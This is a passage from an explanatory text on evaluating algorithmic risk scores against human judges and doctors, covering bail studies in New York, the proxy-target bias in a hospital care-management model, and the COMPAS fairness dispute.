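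One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In a study of sentencing in Virginia that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) assigned each prisoner the reoffending rate of released people with the same risk score. In the example, the 40 people whom both the judge and the model would release have a rearrest rate of 12.5 per cent. At that rate, the 20 jailed people would add two or three rearrests, and the model would easily outperform the judge. But the judge may have jailed them because of something outside the records, such as a threat to leave the state. This method assumes that the judge knows nothing useful beyond the records, an assumption that the comparison is largely meant to test.

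Selective labels can also distort the model itself. If a judge releases young first-time defendants unless they have threatened a witness, the records show outcomes only for those who made no threat. A model fitted to these outcomes will give every young first-time defendant a low score, including those the judge had good reason to jail.

### When a decision has other aims

Even when all outcomes are known, comparing a judge's decisions with a risk ranking can mislead, because the judge may consider more than risk. A judge might release a mother with a 30 per cent risk of missing court and jail a single man with a 25 per cent risk, because jailing her would leave her children without a carer. Measured against the risk ranking, this is an error, but the judge may have intended it. Researchers who treat every departure from the ranking as a bad prediction leave out the judge's other aims, which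 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem.

The problem is worst in sentencing, where judges properly consider retribution and deterrence. Researchers have preferred to study bail because the law often limits bail judges to a few predictions. In the jurisdiction that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) analyses, for example, a defendant's danger to the public is not legally relevant, so the judge is supposed to weigh the risk of flight against the burden of bail. However, judges often set a sum of money instead of ordering detention, so whether defendants go to jail depends partly on whether they can pay.

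### The New York simulation

The best-known attempt to deal with both problems is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They used records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013, which included about 758,000 cases with a pretrial release decision. Their machine-learning model built many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. They chose bail in New York partly because the law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, which left judges less room to pursue other aims.

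They dealt with the missing outcomes by relying on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a second judge in the example's court also sees 100 defendants but releases 90, of whom the police rearrest 18. The two judges' defendants are alike apart from chance differences. A researcher can take the 90 people the lenient judge released and treat the 30 with the highest risk scores as if they had been jailed. This leaves 60 people, as many as the strict judge released, all with known outcomes. If the 30 include 8 of the 18 people rearrested, then 10 of the remaining 60 were rearrested, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 60.

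This comparison only works for policies that jail more people than the lenient judges do. If a policy releases someone whom even the lenient judges jailed, researchers still have to assume what that person would have done. Kleinberg and his co-authors filled in these outcomes, then repeated the simulation under several assumptions about how much the judges' unrecorded information had mattered.

In the simulations, following the model reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. A city could not achieve both reductions in full. "Crime" is misleading here, because the main measure was failure to appear in court.

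Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the judges' mistakes. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. The additional defendants jailed by strict judges came from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than being the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

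The study fitted a second model to the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This model predicted whom the judges would usually release, and following it would have led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions. It kept the judges' general approach but dropped their case-to-case variation. If that variation had mostly come from useful private information, dropping it should have made the results worse. The improvement suggests that much of the variation was noise.

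### What the result depends on

Random assignment is the best supported of the assumptions. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) compares cases from the same courtroom, shift, day of the week and month, and checks that lenient and strict judges received similar defendants.

Other assumptions are harder to check. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argues that pooling all the judges and comparing them with one model requires assuming that a judge's preferences do not depend on the defendant's characteristics, that all judges have the same preferences, and that they all have the same private information. The last assumption matters because the lenient judge, not the model, chose the first ten people to jail in the example above. If lenient judges are unusually good at spotting the worst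 risks, the comparison will wrongly attribute their skill to the model.

Judges' preferences might also explain the finding about current charges. Sunstein (2019), cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, suggests that judges give too much weight to the charge because it comes to mind easily. But a judge might also think that releasing someone accused of a serious offence is worse than releasing a shoplifter with the same risk of missing court. The law may not have allowed that reasoning, but it would still be a preference rather than a prediction error. Kleinberg's results held after allowing for judges being more lenient towards defendants with jobs or spouses, but that check covers only some of the preferences judges might have.

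### A test with weaker assumptions

Rambachan first shows that detecting prediction mistakes requires some assumptions. If a judge may care about every fact in the file for its own sake, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, no set of decisions can be shown to contain a prediction mistake, because any odd choice could reflect an unusual preference or excellent private information.

His test therefore limits both. It lets judges differ in preferences and private information, but it specifies which recorded facts may affect their preferences directly. He and Ludwig tried four versions, in which those facts were none, race alone, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. Everything else in the record may affect a decision only through the predicted risk.

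Outcomes from lenient judges' cases can then be used to limit the range of the missing outcomes. In the example, only 10 of the lenient judge's outcomes are missing, so releasing all 100 defendants would lead to between 18 and 28 rearrests. The 60 people released by the strict judge account for 12 of these, which leaves between 6 and 16 for the 40 people in jail. Their rearrest rate would therefore be between 15 and 40 per cent, whereas without the lenient judge's data it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

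Rambachan calculates such limits separately for each tenth of the range of predicted risk. Suppose that, among defendants of one race aged 25 or under, those a judge released from the riskiest tenth missed court 45 per cent of the time, while those she jailed from the safest tenth would have missed it at most 30 per cent of the time. The judge may use any cut-off for this group and may know things that are not in the file, but if her predictions are accurate, the people she releases have risks below her cut-off and the people she jails have risks above it. Her cut-off would then have to be both above 45 per cent and below 30 per cent, which is impossible, so she must be misjudging risk.

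Rambachan and Ludwig report that at least five of the 25 judges with the most cases (20 per cent) failed this test. More may have made mistakes, because a judge can pass the test when the limits are too wide to reveal them. The mistakes were similar to those Kleinberg found. Judges did not distinguish enough between the safest and the riskiest defendants, and their clearest errors involved these two groups.

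The test could still be unfair to a judge. For instance, the data do not record whether a defendant is married. If family responsibilities make people more likely to miss court and also make the judge more reluctant to jail them, she will deliberately release some high-risk people, and the test will count these releases as mistakes.

The most useful result for policy is that automating some decisions can work better than automating all of them. Rambachan's published 2024 article finds that replacing judges with a model where they make systematic mistakes does better than leaving their decisions as they were. The 2022 draft estimates that replacing these judges' decisions only at the two ends of the risk scale improves outcomes by up to 20 per cent, on a measure that combines missed hearings with the number of people in jail. Replacing all of their decisions had ambiguous effects, and was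 up to 25 per cent worse than the judges under some ways of weighing the two harms.

Both percentages are worst-case figures, which assume the least favourable outcomes that the data allow. A gain under this assumption is therefore fairly secure. The true effect could be much better than the 25 per cent loss, but an official who wanted to replace these judges completely would have to accept the risk of that loss or defend stronger assumptions.

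### The rules judges already follow

A judge who seems to weigh many facts may use only a few. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they considered criminal history, employment and local ties when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In the bail experiment, a two-factor rule best fitted most participants' decisions, and a similar rule appeared in the records of two British courts. In American trademark cases, federal courts apply tests with up to 13 factors, but two of them appear to decide the result.

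Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, tested this on 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decided whether to release defendants on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front. The researchers fitted small decision trees, short sequences of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and pending cases. For 17 of the magistrates, a tree matched at least 85 per cent of the decisions.

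That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it leaves out the cases that none of the good trees could predict, which made up between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's total. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would match most decisions.

The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of the excluded cases. Every one involved a data error, charges in another county, or some detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. Judges do act on unrecorded facts, which is a reason to distrust any method that assumes jailed and released people with the same record are alike. The study did not test whether those facts made the decisions better.

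It also found that the magistrates followed different rules. A magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76 per cent of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. If New York's judges vary as much, the assumption that they share the same preferences and information looks weak.

Some judges may use their extra information well. In another study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, Angelova and colleagues (2025) used random assignment to compare 62 judges with an algorithm. A minority of the judges did better than the algorithm, and they were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a strong predictor of misconduct. A simple rule can predict well, but only if it uses the right facts, as the equation in Dressel and Farid's study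 did with just age and previous convictions.

### Using a simulation to make policy

A simulation can show that judges could make better decisions and roughly where. It estimates what would happen if courts always followed a model. Rambachan and Ludwig call this a thought exercise, since judges would still make the final decision. Measuring how judges use a model's score requires a different kind of study, ideally one that randomly assigns which cases come with a score.

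Kleinberg's result also applies only to the model tested, a machine-learning system that the researchers built for the purpose. Most courts use points tables, such as the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of unaided judges choosing between cash bail and release on a signature. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the PSA did worse than the judges, with more false positives, and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily. A county that adopted the PSA because of the New York simulation would be relying on evidence about a different model.

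New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether their findings still apply there. Other courts could repeat the analysis on their own records, but only if they have enough cases and assign them at random to lenient and strict judges. Each of the 25 New York judges in the analysis had heard at least 5,000 cases. A rural county with two judges could not use this method to find out which of its decisions to automate.

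## Whether the model predicts what the decision should turn on

Comparing a model with a professional requires an outcome to measure. The New York simulation used missed court hearings, and the laboratory experiments used new arrests. A model can outperform a professional on such a measure and still be a poor guide to the decision, because courts and hospitals often care about things that their records do not contain.

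A model might estimate the real outcome, a proxy outcome or the benefit of an action. The real outcome is what the institution wants to prevent or bring about. A proxy outcome is a recorded event that the model predicts instead, and the benefit is the difference an action would make to the real outcome. For Daniel, the invented defendant with two scores of 4, the PSA estimates the chance of a new arrest. The court would rather know the chance that he will commit another crime. To decide whether he should attend two meetings a month, the court also needs to know how much the meetings would lower that chance.

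*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists what eight widely used systems are supposed to predict and what they predict instead. The table shows four of these systems.

| System | Supposed to predict | Predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Rearrest within two years, or a missed hearing | Whether to release a defendant, and on what bail |
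| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Navigate | Dropping out of college | Varies, for example graduation within four years | Whether to offer a student extra help |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health care costs | Whether to put a patient in a special care programme |

Each entry in the third column is a recorded event or amount, not the effect of the decision in the last column.

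### Cost as a proxy for illness

The most detailed evidence on a proxy outcome comes from American health care. Many hospital groups run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the hospitals use models to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) studies one such model, which Wang and colleagues identify as Optum's ImpactPro. For the study, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the model's inputs, scores and target, and data on the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get all of these for a commercial system.

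The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The model did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

The model's predictions of cost were well calibrated for both groups. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The model was much worse at predicting illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

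The two results are compatible because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year among those with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust of doctors and bias by doctors. Whatever the cause, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because Black patients did cost less than White patients who were equally ill.

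The study gives two measures of how much this mattered. The first comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This often-quoted figure shows the size of the gap, but no model could have selected the same patients, because the simulation used data on illnesses they had later.

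The second measure is closer to what a developer could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, changing only what each one predicted, and tested them on patients whose records they had held back. The table covers the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
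|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identify expensive and sick patients reasonably well, so a hospital that checked only predictive accuracy would have seen little difference between them. But the share of Black patients is nearly twice as high in the third model's group as in the first's.

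The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When it kept the predictors and training method the same but used a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

When a model predicts cost as a proxy for illness, adding more data about each patient can make it worse at identifying who is sick. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the same hospital's data to train simple and complex models to predict cost, then checked how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases a year later. Leaving out some predictors could improve both accuracy and equity. This is probably because cost depends on both illness and access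 to care, and some predictors mainly add information about access.

There were reasons to choose cost as the target. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries, in a review of ten leading models, had also judged them by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of target perhaps the most important decision in developing a model. A hospital that wants to save money should choose a different target from one that wants to treat the sickest patients, and neither can use statistical tests to decide which aim to have.

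### Arrests and removals

In the hospital study, researchers could compare cost with diagnoses and blood tests. Courts have no equivalent data, because nobody has a full record of crimes.

Suppose 100 people are released in each of two neighbourhoods, and 30 in each commit a new crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 20 of the 30 offenders there, but only 10 of the 30 in the second. A perfectly calibrated model of arrests would give people in the first neighbourhood a risk of 20 per cent and people in the second 10 per cent. A judge who reads these figures as the risk of crime will think the first group is twice as dangerous, although both groups offend at the same rate. Testing the model on later arrests will not reveal the mistake, because those records are affected by the same difference in policing. Wang and colleagues argue that American arrest data probably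 overstate the risk posed by Black defendants, because police watch them more closely.

Missed hearings are a better target in this respect, because the court records them itself. But it records the same failure for a defendant who left the state as for one who could not get time off work, and a judge might want to treat the two very differently.

Some models predict an institution's own decisions. The Allegheny tool, a child protection model, predicts foster care placement because the agency has no record of which children were maltreated. A placement shows that officials thought a child was unsafe, so a model that predicts placements well may be learning both what officials tend to do and what happens to children. Facebook's suicide prediction system similarly predicted whether someone had assessed a person as high risk. Insurers that predict how long a patient will stay in care face a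 related problem, because past stays may not match what patients needed.

Supporters of models can reply that professionals learn from the same flawed signals. A bail judge hears about arrests but not undetected crimes. A caseworker who has seen many removals has mostly seen colleagues' decisions. The hospital study offers some support for this reply. Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, with access to patients' records, and 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. The doctors did little to correct the bias in the scores, although they worked from the model's lists and might have chosen differently without them.

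The reply makes the comparison more even, but it doesn't justify a bad target. If both the judge and the model rely on arrests, a better score at predicting arrests is weak evidence of better decisions about crime. A model does have the advantage that somebody has written its target down. A hospital can find out that its model predicts cost and ask for a different one, but it would struggle to find out what each of its doctors has learned to treat as a sign of need, let alone change it. The drawback is that a single bad target affects every hospital that buys the product.

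### Risk and benefit

Even a perfect measure of need would not establish which patients will benefit most from the care programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hospitals want to enrol those patients, and that finding them means estimating the programme's effect on each patient. Because this is difficult, hospitals instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

The assumption is sometimes reasonable. In a 2015 paper that Wang and colleagues discuss, Kleinberg and others describe decisions that need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, since the umbrella does not affect the weather and everyone knows what it does. Their main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery is long, so a patient who dies within a year of the operation gains little from it. The paper estimates that if Medicare, the public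 insurer for older Americans, gave the operations of its riskiest 10 per cent of patients to lower-risk candidates, it would avert 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived longer than a year.

Wang and colleagues think that umbrella cases are rare, and that this is not one of them. The calculation treats all patients with the same risk of death as gaining equally from surgery, although some recover slowly or have complications, and some care more than others about walking again. For every futile operation averted, nearly four people would also have to wait for theirs. Wang and colleagues accept that their objection is weaker if the hospital diverts only the riskiest 1 per cent of operations, because at that extreme a high risk of death is nearly equivalent to a low benefit from surgery.

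In most cases, what a model predicts can more easily differ from what the decision should depend on. A college might correctly predict that two students will drop out, when one is failing and the other is moving to another city. Tutoring could help the first student but not the second.

### Patients who looked safe because of their care

Past data can also give the wrong impression of who needs help. Wang and colleagues cite a model for pneumonia patients that rated those with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals often put these patients in intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. The model's predictions reflected the lower risk but did not account for the treatment that caused it.

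In an invented example, 100 pneumonia patients with asthma are treated in intensive care and 5 die, but 20 would have died on an ordinary ward. Another 100 patients, without asthma, are treated on an ordinary ward and 10 die. A model fitted to these records correctly predicts a 5 per cent risk of death for the first group and 10 per cent for the second. If the hospital used those predictions to allocate intensive care beds, it would move the asthma patients to the ward, where 15 more of them would die.

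The model's predictions are accurate as long as doctors treat patients as before, but become wrong when the hospital uses them to change treatment. Testing on past records therefore does not expose the problem. Wang and colleagues expect similar cases in most fields, because if a problem is serious enough for someone to build a model, people have probably already tried to help. The care management data may contain such a case. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed the data and found that cost, as a measure of health, misclassified patients at different rates depending on whether they were in the programme. Enrolled patients may cost more for the same illnesses because nurses supervise them more closely and arrange more care.

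### Predictions that make themselves true

A model can also look better after it has done harm. In an invented example, a hospital gives an exhausting treatment to 200 patients, 100 of them frail. Of the frail patients, 60 die, but 80 would have died without the treatment. Of the other 100 patients, 20 die with treatment. A model fitted to these records predicts a 60 per cent risk of death for frail patients and 20 per cent for everyone else. The hospital then decides to stop giving the treatment to patients with a risk above 50 per cent, because it seems to do them little good.

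| Policy | Deaths among frail patients | Deaths among others | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Treat only those with a predicted risk below 50% | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.80 |

The hospital withholds treatment from frail patients because the model predicts they will do badly, and this makes them do worse. Twenty more people die, but the model's AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.80, so anyone who monitored only the AUC would report an improvement.

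Checking the model's calibration would give some warning here, because 80 per cent of the frail patients die instead of the predicted 60. But the hospital might then refit the model to the new deaths. Frail patients would get a score of 80 per cent, the predictions would match the results, and the policy would look even more justified.

Perfect calibration does not show that a model helps patients either. If patients with each score die at the predicted rate both before and after the hospital starts using the model, using it has not changed the overall death rate at any score. If a model helps, some of its predictions should turn out wrong, for example when a patient flagged as high-risk gets extra care and survives. Good predictions after adoption are consistent with benefit, harm or no effect, so a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model.

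The same thing can happen in courts and banks. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. A lender that charges a risky borrower more can make the loan harder to repay.

### Scores for each possible decision

One response is to estimate what would happen under each decision. Imai and colleagues define four types of defendant by whether they would be rearrested if released without cash bail and whether they would be rearrested if the judge imposed it. "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested in either case, and "hopeless" ones would be rearrested in both. "Preventable" defendants would be rearrested only if released without cash bail, and "backlash" defendants only if the judge imposed it, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail.

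An ordinary risk score estimates the chance of rearrest after release without bail, which is the share of preventable and hopeless cases combined. The benefit of bail is the rearrest rate without it minus the rate with it. Hopeless cases appear in both rates and cancel out, so the benefit equals the preventable share minus the backlash share. The table uses two invented groups of 100 defendants to show how far the benefit can differ from the risk.

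| | Safe | Preventable | Backlash | Hopeless | Rearrests without bail | Rearrests with bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Group B | 75 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

A court that imposed bail on the riskier group would choose group A, where bail prevents no rearrests overall, rather than group B, where it would prevent 20.

Nobody can observe which type a defendant is, because each defendant gets only one decision. Group A would produce exactly the same records if it had 55 safe defendants, 45 hopeless ones and no others. Imai and colleagues deal with this by restricting how a court may value the results. The court can assign a loss to a rearrest, to bail and to the regret of imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, but these losses must be added together. The total then depends only on the two rearrest rates, which researchers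 can estimate without knowing anyone's type. With just two decisions and two outcomes, this method gives the same choices as an ordinary weighing of losses. It adds more when a judge has several options, such as low bail, high bail and detention.

Estimating the two rates is still hard. Imai and colleagues use a trial in four Utah counties that randomly determined whether judges saw the PSA. In some cases, judges did not see the PSA, but it would have recommended release without cash bail. Among these defendants, 9.8 per cent of those released without cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 14 per cent of those given bail. Bail may have made rearrest more likely, or judges may have imposed it on people who were already riskier. To separate these explanations, the researchers have to assume that they recorded everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's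 behaviour.

That assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most places, because judges there made the first decision from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including the arresting officer's written account. It would be less plausible in a court where judges meet the defendant. *Triage Score* provides a method for evaluating decisions rather than a finished score that a court could adopt.

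*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot in an employment service that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting the programme likely to help each jobseeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even a tool that predicts the right thing may change nothing.

### When better prediction is worth paying for

An institution with the money for a better model could usually spend it on something else. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that services that use predictions to ration help might serve their aims better by providing more help than by choosing more carefully who gets it.

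In a hypothetical school district, 200 of 1,000 students will drop out. A mentoring scheme has 100 places and keeps in school one in five of the future dropouts it reaches. If the district allocates places by lottery, the scheme will reach about 20 future dropouts and keep 4 of them in school. If a model can identify a group of 200 students with a 40 per cent risk of dropping out, giving all the places to students in that group will reach about 40 future dropouts and keep 8 in school. The district would need 200 places to do as well by lottery, so using the model has the same effect as adding 100 places.

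Improving the model brings a smaller gain. If a better version finds students with a 50 per cent risk, the scheme prevents 10 dropouts. The district could get the same result by keeping the old model and adding 25 places, so the improvement is better value only if it costs less than those places. As the scheme grows, the model matters less, and once every student has a place it makes no difference.

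The calculation also assumes that mentoring works equally well for everyone. Suppose it prevents only one in ten dropouts in the 40 per cent group, but one in five among other students. Giving the 100 places to the 40 per cent group would then prevent 4 dropouts, while giving them to students with a 25 per cent risk would prevent 5. The district could do better by passing over the students most likely to drop out, but it couldn't learn this from their risk scores alone.

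Evidence from real schools is mixed. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are at risk. An observational study by Perdomo and colleagues (2023), which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites, suggests that the system had little or no effect on students' success. This could be because schools did not act on the warnings, or because they had nothing effective to offer those pupils. At Georgia State University, an advising scheme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

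Ludwig and colleagues (2024), cited in the same paper, argue that public spending on statistical models can have an infinite return, which in public finance means that it benefits people at no net cost to the government. They argue this partly because one place can use a model that another has built. But a borrowed model may predict less well in a new place, and the agency still has to pay staff to run it, check it and respond to its output.

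Institutions can address some problems without predictions about individuals. Wang and colleagues cite research by Fishbane and others finding that reminding defendants of their court dates reduced missed hearings. A court can send reminders to everyone. If 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss a hearing and reminders prevent one in ten missed hearings, sending them to all 1,000 prevents 20. Using a model to send them only to the 200 defendants with a 40 per cent risk would prevent 8 and save the cost of 800 messages.

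Jailing those 200 defendants would prevent 80 missed hearings, but it would also jail 120 people who would have turned up. Good prediction is therefore more valuable when the action is scarce or harmful than when it is cheap and harmless. Even with reminders, 180 of the 1,000 defendants would still miss court, so courts would still have to decide on bail. Reminders also make existing risk scores too high, because developers fitted the scores to defendants who did not get reminders.

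### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues combine several of these problems into a general argument. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and making decisions about them based on that prediction. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has accepted them for those reasons.
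2. A system that does not live up to these claims is not a legitimate way to exercise power over people.
3. Seven flaws undermine the claims, and they arise from steps that every developer has to take, such as choosing a target and collecting past cases.
4. Technical changes cannot remove the flaws without giving up what made the approach attractive.
5. Therefore everyone should presume that such a system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

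The seven flaws are proxy targets, the gap between predicting an outcome and improving it, data from the wrong population, the limited predictability of people's lives, unequal errors between groups, the expense of proper appeals, and people's efforts to change their scores. Wang and colleagues illustrate the last with a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. People whose kidneys failed at a young age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have weakened their incentive to look after their kidneys.

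The evidence for the third premise is a review of eight systems, which found some sign of every flaw in every system. In more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, the evidence is partial, meaning it comes from a similar system or from Wang and colleagues' own reasoning. They attribute this partly to developers' secrecy, which is fair, but the claim is still better supported for COMPAS and the Allegheny tool than for a life insurance model that few outsiders have studied.

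The fourth premise is the most doubtful. In the hospital study, changing only the model's target removed most of the measured racial gap. Wang and colleagues allow that developers can test a system's effects experimentally or use a simple formula that people can check, but they say each such change moves the system slightly away from predictive optimization as they define it. To that extent the premise is true by definition, and a court or hospital could accept the whole argument and still adopt a repaired model.

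A more basic reply is that if an agency scraps its model, somebody still has to decide who gets bail or a place on the programme, and that person will usually make informal predictions too. Like a model, a bail judge learns from arrests, rarely finds out whether bail helped, and may be swayed by a defendant who knows how to behave in court. Some of the New York judges in Rambachan's test made systematic prediction mistakes. If these flaws make a model presumptively illegitimate, they seem to count against the judge as well, so the burden of proof should not fall on developers alone.

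Wang and colleagues partly accept this. They say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative that avoids its flaws would cause other serious harm. They also suggest alternatives that do not depend on predictions about individuals, such as a lottery among qualified applicants or priority for broad categories of people. Their main example is the early American rollout of Covid-19 vaccines, which gave priority to health workers and older people. The public could understand and debate these categories, and officials put health workers first partly to recognise the risks they had taken. But officials prioritised older people because age strongly predicted death, so this system also used a prediction, though a simple one.

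The reply is strongest where the law calls for a prediction, as bail law in New York did, and weaker where an agency has been dividing up help on other grounds. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes research by Johnson and Zhang (2022) on priority rules for housing vouchers in the United States. These rules reflect a loose mixture of ideas about who deserves help, who has local ties and who is in poor health. Replacing them with a risk score would change the grounds on which people get housing, and better predictions cannot justify that change.

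## Whether the errors fall fairly across groups

Changing what the model predicts removed most of the racial gap that the hospital study measured. But a model with a perfect target still makes mistakes, and may make more of them for one group than another. Whether that is unfair depends on how fairness is defined, and the main definitions conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2014 police in Florida arrested Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record, for taking a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS rated her 8 out of 10 for risk of reoffending. It gave a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, after his arrest for shoplifting. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing from a warehouse. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) described both cases in *Machine Bias*, published by the news organisation ProPublica,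 and accused the tool of bias against Black people.

Two cases prove little, but the reporters also obtained scores and records of later arrests for thousands of defendants in Broward County. The table gives the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts a defendant as flagged if the score is 5 or more. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flagged. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it did not flag.

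| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe (now Equivant), which made COMPAS, replied that its flags were about equally reliable for both groups, and the last row of the table supports this claim.

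Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica calculated what share of the people with no new arrest had been flagged by the tool. Northpointe calculated what share of the flagged people had a new arrest. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be arrested again, so Northpointe's figure is more useful in court. A defendant who would stay out of trouble if released has more reason to care about ProPublica's.

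Critics also attacked ProPublica's methods, with less effect. Some thought its threshold was too low, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found large differences in error rates at a higher threshold too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that a mistake in building the dataset had inflated the share of people with a new arrest from about 36 to 45 per cent. This made the flags look more reliable than they were, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates.

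### Three meanings of a fair score

The dispute involves three definitions of fairness. One is equal calibration, which means that people with the same score have the predicted outcome at the same rate, whatever their group. COMPAS roughly meets this standard for race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants who scored 7, 60 per cent of white people and 61 per cent of Black people reoffended.

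Equal predictive value requires that, among people flagged for scoring above the threshold, the same share of each group have the outcome. Northpointe used this standard in its defence. Calibration does not guarantee equal predictive value, because the mix of scores above the threshold can differ between groups. Suppose every flagged person has a risk of either 40 or 80 per cent. If half of the flagged people in one group have a risk of 40 per cent, 60 per cent of that group's flagged people will have the outcome. If three quarters of the flagged people in another group have a risk of 40 per cent, only 50 per cent will.

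Equal error rates, the standard behind ProPublica's accusation, require the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group.

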